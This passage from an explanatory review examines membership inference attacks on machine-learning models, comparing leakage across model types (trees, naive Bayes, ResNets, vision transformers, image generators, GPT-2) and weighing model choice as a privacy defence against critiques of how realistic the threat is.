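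Knolle and colleagues call an AUC of 0.95 or more near-perfect attack success, but an attacker limited to a 0.1% false positive rate would still miss most patients who meet that threshold. If the two bell curves are equally wide and the AUC is exactly 0.95, the attacker detects the patient's data in about 22% of the models trained on it, or 50% at a 1% false positive rate.

To test the effect of capacity, Knolle and colleagues trained larger networks on the skin photographs and one of the chest X-ray collections. The wide residual networks (WRN) are convolutional, and the vision transformers (ViT) process an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows the results for the skin photographs. This dataset has no patient identifiers, so they treated each image as a separate patient.

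| Network | Patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 | Approximate number among 16,523 |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2 | None | 0 |
| WRN-40-4 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| ViT-B/16, images of 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| ViT-B/16, images of 128 × 128 pixels | 1 in 10 | 1,650 |

The models in the table differ in more than size. The earlier rows are convolutional networks and the later ones are transformers, and the last model was pretrained on more than 14 million natural images. For lack of computing power, Knolle and colleagues also reused the training settings they had tuned for the small networks. The biggest jump, from 1 in 1,000 patients to 1 in 10, is between two versions of the same transformer with almost the same number of parameters. The second version received images with four times as many pixels, and the extra detail may make individual photographs easier to memorise. The experiment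 shows that the more powerful models exposed far more people, but not that the number of parameters caused the increase.

On the skin photographs, the more exposed models also gave better diagnoses. Knolle and colleagues connect this to a theory that, when data contain many rare cases, a model has to fit unusual training records to do well on similar new ones. On the chest X-rays, exposure again rose with capacity, though from a lower level, but the larger models, the vision transformers, diagnosed less accurately than the convolutional networks.

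The most exposed records often came from small groups. The mammogram networks predicted only breast density and received no information about tumours, yet images with findings suspicious for cancer were about 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. In the emergency-department data, records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% as overall.

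Some of this risk remains when the attacker knows less. In the emergency-department data, attacks still had high AUCs for some patients when the attacker had only 20 features, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Knolle and colleagues also attacked two published chest X-ray models, using a third published model as their only shadow model, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so these attacks may have succeeded partly because the hospitals' images differed.

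### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so each unit in its early layers responds to only a small area. A transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from different patches. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, compared two convolutional ResNets with two Swin transformers, which apply attention within windows that shift from layer to layer. ResNet-50 has 23.5 million parameters and Swin-T has 27.5 million, while ResNet-101 has 42.5 million and Swin-S has 48.8 million. They trained all four models with the same recipe until each classified more than 99% of its training images correctly. The table gives LiRA's results in per cent.

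| Data and model | Test accuracy | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 86.3 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 87.1 | 66.7 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-S | 86.4 | 73.9 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 56.3 | 94.3 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 60.0 | 97.6 | 28.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 56.5 | 93.8 | 21.3 |
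| CIFAR-100, Swin-S | 59.0 | 96.4 | 31.0 |

The transformers leaked more in every pair. Overfitting, at least as measured by the generalisation gap, does not explain this. On CIFAR-100, the transformers leaked more despite having smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues also report the same ranking whenever they compared networks with equal gaps.

The apparent size of the difference depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10, the AUCs of ResNet-50 and Swin-T differ by 9 points, but at the strict false positive rate LiRA found only about half a percentage point more of the transformer's members than of the ResNet's, hardly more than the variation between runs. The dataset mattered much more than the architecture. The share of members found was six to eight times as high on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, but at most 1.5 times as high for a Swin transformer as for a ResNet. Size mattered little within each family.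 ResNet-101 has nearly twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, but the share of its members found was slightly higher on CIFAR-10 and slightly lower on CIFAR-100.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transformers' leakage to four parts of the network: attention, the activation layers (the non-linear functions between weighted sums), the stem (the first layers, which receive the image) and the normalisation layers, which rescale signals. Their own results cast doubt on the role of attention, because the most exposed network was ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers but has no attention. On CIFAR-10, their shadow-model attack was 74.7% accurate against ConvNeXt-T, 69.0% against the transformer Swin-T and 63.9% against the convolutional ResNet-50, although the three networks' test accuracies were within about a point of one another. Apart from ConvNeXt-T,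 the transformers were more exposed than the convolutional networks, with the attack about 68% accurate against two other transformers and 61% to 62% accurate against two other convolutional networks.

The evidence that attention increases privacy risk comes from a different attack, gradient inversion. Several hospitals might train a model together by sending weight updates to a central server instead of sharing their records. An attacker at the server can reconstruct a training image by searching for one that would produce the update a hospital sent. Zhang and colleagues ran this attack on a vision transformer, using the updates from one part of the network at a time. Among the parts inside the transformer's repeated blocks, the attention layers gave the most accurate reconstruction, with an average squared error of 0.0020, compared with 0.0036 for the fully connected layers and 0.0040 for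 the normalisation layers. The stem, which comes before those blocks, gave an error of almost zero. But a weight update can reveal an image whether or not the finished model has memorised it, so these figures do not show that attention makes membership inference easier.

The case against the other three parts is somewhat stronger. Zhang and colleagues converted ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T in 14 steps and attacked each version with gradient inversion. They singled out three steps as significant, using a threshold of a fall in reconstruction error of more than half. Removing activation layers cut the error by 98%, and replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation cut it by 75%, but changing the stem cut it by only 41%, which misses the threshold. They then tested the three changes with membership inference and found that each one increased leakage. The result for normalisation is hard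 to reconcile with the 2026 experiment described earlier, in which networks with batch normalisation memorised mislabelled records more consistently than networks without it. However, that experiment did not compare batch with layer normalisation, so both findings may be right.

Comparing networks trained with one shared recipe may also be unfair. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shared recipe rules out training as an explanation, but it only rules out differences in the recipe, which may still suit one network better than another. They chose a modern procedure because transformers need one. It ran for 300 passes through the data and blended training images with one another, while ResNets traditionally use a simpler procedure. Training choices can matter more than the difference they found. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's advantage under LiRA was about 11 points higher against Swin-T than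 against ResNet-50. Khalil and colleagues found that when they changed only the training method, the advantage against a single DenseNet ranged from 7.5 to 37.0 points.

A result from Zhang and colleagues partly answers this objection. They ran the shadow-model attack at many stages of training on CIFAR-10, and the attack always did better against Swin-T than against ResNet-50, so stopping both networks earlier would not have reversed the ranking. A fuller test would tune each architecture separately and compare their whole curves of accuracy against leakage, as Tan and colleagues did for networks of different widths.

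A broader comparison suggests that most of an architecture's effect on leakage is visible in the model's losses. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* covers ten image classifiers with between 270,000 and 86 million parameters, including a pretrained vision transformer. A line fitted to the models' losses predicted the share of members that LiRA finds at a 0.1% false positive rate, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. When the researchers left out each architecture in turn and predicted its leakage from the others, the error rose only to 3.8 points. Leaving out each dataset instead raised the error to 6.4 points. Predictions from the accuracy gap had an error of 8.6 points even with all the models included.

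An auditor could therefore estimate the leakage of an unfamiliar image classifier without knowing much about how its type of architecture behaves. However, the estimate is too coarse to detect small differences between models. Its typical error is several times the half-point difference that Zhang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, and about as large as the 5-point difference between ResNet-50 and Swin-T on CIFAR-100.

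Language models leak membership differently from image classifiers. The same paper divides LiRA's evidence about a record into two parts: how much training on the record narrows the spread of the model's predictions for it, and how far training shifts their average. The narrowing is strong in image classifiers, but the spread hardly narrowed in five GPT-2 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, so an attacker could use only the shift in the average. The best loss-based forecast for these models was the AUC of the simple loss attack, with a typical error of 1.8 points.

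The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the data. Web text contains many near-copies, so a language model's prediction for a passage is largely determined before it trains on that passage. The model's loss on a passage also averages over many words, most of which provide no evidence of membership. One of the image classifiers that fit the first line is a transformer, like GPT-2, so attention alone cannot explain the difference.

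### Image generators

Autoregressive image generators encode an image as a sequence of tokens and predict each token, or group of tokens, from the earlier ones. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, 2025) attacked three autoregressive families trained on ImageNet, more than a million labelled photographs. The table gives the share of members their best attack found at a 1% false positive rate, from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

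| Family | Members found (%) |
|---|---|
| VAR | 3.1, 9.3, 25.4, 94.6 |
| RAR | 4.3, 8.7, 26.1, 49.8 |
| MAR | 2.1, 2.6, 3.4 |

Leakage rose with model size in the VAR, RAR and MAR families. The VAR models range from 310 million to 2.1 billion parameters. Kowalczuk and colleagues also reconstructed 698 training images from the largest VAR model, 36 from the largest RAR model and 5 from the largest MAR model, but none from the smaller versions. The MAR family may leak less because it generates its tokens with a small diffusion model. Among ordinary diffusion models, the most exposed had a detection rate of only 6.4%.

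The comparison between families depends on the attack. Attacks borrowed from language models found only 16.7% of the largest VAR model's members, and the 94.6% came from a new attack that compares the model's predictions with and without the image's class label. A better attack on diffusion models might raise their figure too. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by running the same simple loss-based attack on both kinds of model. It beat guessing on the autoregressive models but not on the diffusion models. But a diffusion model's loss on an image varies with the random noise added to the image, which puts a simple loss attack at a disadvantage.

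Diffusion models can also be highly vulnerable to membership inference. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) attacked models trained on faces and on medical images. Attacks that used the loss at steps with little added noise identified up to 100% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The attacks became less effective as the number of training images grew, so the much larger ImageNet training set may partly explain the low leakage that Kowalczuk and colleagues measured.

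## Whether changing the model type changes the risk

Knowing that a model is a decision tree helps predict how well an attack on it will do, but training another type of model would not necessarily reduce the risk. Suppose researchers mostly train trees on small tables of patient records and neural networks on large image collections. Attacks would then do better against trees even if the algorithm made no difference, because membership is easier to infer when the dataset is small. The 2023 meta-analysis could only partly adjust for such differences.

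Experiments that train several types on the same records avoid this problem, because the researcher sets the type regardless of the data. Truex and colleagues found that attacks did better against their trees than against their naive Bayes models, and switching models caused that difference. It is unclear how much of it came from the type itself and how much from the settings, accuracy and attack that went with it.

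### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test trains every model type on the same records, tunes each with equal effort, compares models that are accurate enough to use, and runs an attack that works well against each type.

A comparison of model types should not hold the generalisation gap fixed. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022) explain why, using network size as an example. The shadow-model attack was 58% accurate on networks with about 13,000 parameters and 94% accurate on networks with 1.3 million, a difference of 36 points. Among networks with similar gaps, the estimated effect of size was only 8 points. Someone deciding how large a network to train needs the 36-point figure, because the larger network also has a larger gap. The same reasoning applies to choosing a model type.

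Baluta and colleagues also show that the effect of changing the model type can depend on how the owner trains the model. Across three image datasets, they estimated that network size added 15 points to the attack's accuracy when the networks were trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and nothing when they were trained with squared error. These estimates depend on assumptions about what causes what. For another shadow-model attack, the estimated effect of the gap was 12 points under one assumption and 68 under another.

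Published comparisons of model types usually hold the data fixed, but few tune the models much. Truex and colleagues describe a single version of each type, such as k-nearest neighbours with k = 5. Preen and Smith, in *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models*, tried about 18,000 combinations of settings and recorded both accuracy and leakage, but only for decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks and transformers with the same recipe, which may have suited one better than the other. Tan and colleagues came closest to a fair test among neural networks by comparing networks of different widths at equal accuracy and at equal leakage.

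Accuracy matters because a model that always predicts the most common class leaks almost nothing but is useless. None of Truex and colleagues' tables gives the accuracy of their four target types, so their results don't show how much accuracy an owner would lose by switching. Pêra and colleagues reported accuracy, and three of their six types (the neural network, XGBoost and logistic regression) happened to be almost equally accurate on new records, but the correctness attack was 6 to 8 points more accurate against XGBoost than against the other two.

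This is the best available evidence that switching between model families can reduce average exposure without making the model less useful. The owner may not have to switch, though. Preen and Smith found that avoiding the riskiest settings usually reduced the accuracy of tree-based models only slightly, so an XGBoost model with safer settings might close much of the gap.

### Whether the ranking reflects the attacker's choices

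The ranking of model types could also result from how the attack is set up. An attacker has to choose model types for the shadow models and the attack model, and perhaps trees look exposed only because the usual choices work especially well against them.

Truex and colleagues measured attack accuracy for all 64 combinations of four target types, four shadow types and four attack-model types. They then fixed one of the three choices at a time and measured how much accuracy varied with the other two. On CIFAR-10, the average standard deviation was 6.4 points with the target type fixed, 12.3 with the shadow type fixed and 13.7 with the attack-model type fixed. Fixing the target type also left the least variation on the other six datasets. They conclude that the target's type affects attack accuracy much more than the attacker's choices do.

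The 6.4 is an average of four very different figures, which can be calculated from the CIFAR-10 results:

| Target type | Lowest attack accuracy (%) | Highest attack accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 60.5 | 90.5 | 12.0 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 50.3 | 69.9 | 7.1 |
| Logistic regression | 50.0 | 67.6 | 6.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 50.0 | 50.6 | 0.2 |

Naive Bayes lowers the average because every attack on it failed. When the target was the tree, attacks that used naive Bayes shadow models never exceeded 67%, while most of the other combinations exceeded 80%.

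Splitting the variance of the 64 results gives a fairer measure. The target type on its own accounts for 69% of the variance, the shadow type for 11% and the attack-model type for 1%. The remaining 19% comes from particular combinations of the three that work unusually well or badly.

Which model is most exposed hardly depends on the attacker. The tree was the most exposed target in 15 of the 16 pairings of shadow and attack model, and in the other, logistic regression led by less than a point. Naive Bayes was the least exposed in 12 pairings, and in the other four the attack on logistic regression did no better than guessing. The order of logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours depends more on the attacker. Logistic regression was more exposed in all four pairings that used it as the shadow model, but in only one of the other 12.

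Truex and colleagues also list the most successful combination for each of the seven datasets. The target is a decision tree in every case, after correcting what seem to be swapped labels in the Purchases-100 row.

Keeping the model type secret would probably not protect a tree for long. In five of the seven best combinations, the shadow models were a different type from the target. An attacker who used only trees came within 0.16 points of the best result on every dataset, and one who does not know the type can also try several.

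All 64 combinations are versions of one attack, though, and Truex and colleagues judged them by average accuracy. A stronger attack could still change the lower ranks. For example, Long and colleagues' attack did better against naive Bayes than Truex and colleagues' did, although a smaller training set probably explains part of the difference.

### The record, the attack or the model

If the same records were vulnerable under every model and every attack, changing the model type would do little to protect them. Conti, Li and Picek (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Data Points Under Multiple Membership Inference Attacks*, looked for such records by running 77 attacks on neural networks. Most of the attacks train a classifier on a summary of the target's output, 16 compare a single number with a threshold, and one is the correctness attack. None of them is LiRA. The researchers took 40,000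 records each from CIFAR-10, the MNIST digits and the 100-class purchase data. They split each set at random at least 20 times, usually training a target network on 10,000 records each time. Each record's score was the share of attacks that correctly called it a member, averaged over the networks trained on it.

On the purchase data, changing only the network architecture lowered the average accuracy of the 77 attacks from 77.9% to 54.8%. Conti and colleagues name the generalisation gap, the dataset and the architecture as the main factors. They call the variation between attacks on the same kind of network relatively small, but the largest variance they report, 0.02, corresponds to a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, and the best and worst attacks on the more exposed purchase network were 39.5 points apart.

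To test how much exposure depends on the record, they retrained the target networks on the same data with new random starting weights and compared the 400 highest-scoring records before and after. On the purchase data, where the networks overfitted most, 236 of the 400 reappeared, compared with 68 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on MNIST. Two random lists of 400 from 40,000 records would share about four, so some records are more exposed than others. But on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the new starting weights replaced most of the list. When they retrained only the attack models on CIFAR-10, just 42 of the 400 stayed on the list.

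A high score does not necessarily mean that a record leaks. An attack that answers "member" for an easy image whether or not it was in the training data is right every time the image was a member, but its answer reveals nothing. Conti and colleagues' attacks did tend to answer "member", and most of the records with the highest scores as members were not among those the attacks best identified as non-members.

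They also report that some attacks with an overall accuracy near 50% were right every time about certain records, each tested on 8 to 12 networks. Chance alone could explain this. With ten networks per record, random guessing would be right every time for about 39 of 40,000 records.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined seven attacks, including LiRA, in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) and found a similar instability. They ran each attack several times on the same target with different random seeds and measured the overlap between the sets of correctly identified members, dividing the number of members found by both runs by the number found by either. The average overlap was below 0.4 for every attack that involves randomness. At 0.4, two runs that each find 1,000 members have about 570 in common. The overlap between different attacks was even lower. At a 0.1% false positive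 rate, most attacks found fewer than 10 members in every run, out of about 15,000.

Exposure therefore depends on the record, the model and the attack together. The record matters most when the model overfits heavily. Both experiments used only neural networks, so they do not show whether a tree and a logistic regression would expose the same patients. The two groups would probably overlap, because trees, linear models and naive Bayes all tend to expose unusual records most. Changing the model type would then mostly affect how exposed the unusual patients are, and ordinary patients would be fairly safe with either type.

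### Model choice as a defence

Truex and colleagues suggest that providers worried about membership inference take it into account when choosing a model type, and name naive Bayes as a possible choice. Pêra and colleagues' averages over nine tabular datasets give a rough idea of what such swaps would cost:

| Swap | Change in accuracy on new records (points) | Change in accuracy of the correctness attack (points) |
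|---|---|---|
| Decision tree to naive Bayes | +4.5 | −6.2 |
| Decision tree to logistic regression | +14.4 | −4.1 |
| XGBoost to logistic regression | −0.1 | −7.6 |
| XGBoost to naive Bayes | −10.0 | −9.7 |
| Neural network to naive Bayes | −10.4 | −3.4 |

Naive Bayes was more accurate than a single decision tree and less exposed to membership inference, but logistic regression was much more accurate than naive Bayes and only slightly more exposed. Naive Bayes was about 10 points less accurate than the neural network or XGBoost, which could be too large a loss for a hospital choosing drug doses. The difference in accuracy depends on the data, since naive Bayes was the most accurate of Long and colleagues' three model types when they trained on data from only 1,000 shoppers.

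Changing how a model is trained can reduce the risk as much as changing its type. Truex and colleagues cite an attack that was 83% accurate against a neural network trained on Texas hospital records. A penalty on large weights reduced the attack's accuracy to 66% and raised the network's accuracy from 55% to 56%. A penalty five times as strong reduced the attack's accuracy to 52%, close to guessing, but the network's accuracy fell to 35%. Similar adjustments also reduce the risk for tree-based models.

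Changing the model type can also replace one privacy risk with another. In Truex and colleagues' results, k-nearest neighbours looks much safer than a decision tree, but its model file includes the training data, so a clinic that receives the file also receives the record of every patient in that data.

No model type guarantees protection against membership inference. Long and colleagues found that even naive Bayes trained on 1.6 million records can expose an unusual person. Preen and Smith point out that checks needing little computation can rule a model out as too risky but can't show that it is safe. Average results by model type can at best help rule models out. An owner who needs a limit on the risk that holds against every attack has to use something like differential privacy, which usually lowers accuracy.

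### How realistic the threat is

Some researchers doubt that the risk is large enough to influence the choice of model. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, set conditions that an attack on a classifier should meet to count as a real threat. The data must be sensitive, and the target must have a gap of at most 10 points and an accuracy within 5% of the best published result. The attack must be at least 95% precise when one person in ten is a member, and must not need too much computing.

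Jebreel and colleagues applied these conditions to 13 well-known attacks on neural networks, covering 61 pairs of attack and dataset. Only 37 pairs came with enough information to calculate the gap, and the target was both accurate enough and not overfitted in only seven of those. The attack was precise enough in 16 of the 61 pairs. No attack met all the conditions. They conclude that these attacks are weak threats in practice and do not justify defences that make models less accurate.

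In Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments, standard measures against overfitting considerably weakened the LiRA attack, and using a pretrained network weakened it further while improving accuracy. The switch to a pretrained network also replaced a ResNet with an EfficientNet-V2 and changed the training images and settings. An owner can therefore get a safer and more accurate model by changing all of these together, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

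The conditions suit image classifiers better than models trained on tables. On images, the most accurate networks tend to generalise well, so it is reasonable to ignore attacks that work only on overfitted ones. On Pêra and colleagues' tables, XGBoost had an average generalisation gap of 26.8 points but was still among the most accurate types. It would fail the review's test as unrealistic, even though an owner has good reason to use it.

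The condition on computing is also too strict for tabular data, because the review classes any attack that trains two or more additional models as computationally demanding. Tree-based models take so little computation to train that Preen and Smith's experiment works out to about 18 million shadow models per dataset. An attacker testing one hospital's model needs perhaps a hundred shadow models.

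Jebreel and colleagues also argue that an attack is unreliable if it flags different people when the model or the attack starts from another random seed. Wang and colleagues argue instead that this kind of instability means a single run understates the risk, because other runs and other attacks find members that it missed. On a CIFAR-10 network, combining attacks found five times as many members as the best single attack at a 0.1% false positive rate.

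Both conclusions can be right, because one is about how far an attacker can trust a single accusation and the other is about how many people are exposed. Repeating the attack makes accusations more reliable. When Wang and colleagues ran LiRA repeatedly at a 10% false positive rate and kept only the records it flagged every time, more than 95% of those records were members. But half the candidates in that test were members. If only one in ten were, a precision of 95% would fall to about 68%, well short of the review's standard. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's ranking of records by risk is more stable than the set it flags at a strict threshold, so an owner who wants to know which patients are exposed should rank them over several runs.

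The most serious objection to the review is that its conditions apply to whole models and average results, while a model with a small gap can still expose a few people badly. In Knolle and colleagues' audit of medical AI, attacks performed close to guessing overall, yet some patients were almost fully identifiable. A hospital that compared two model types only by such averages could see no difference and choose the one that exposes more of its patients.
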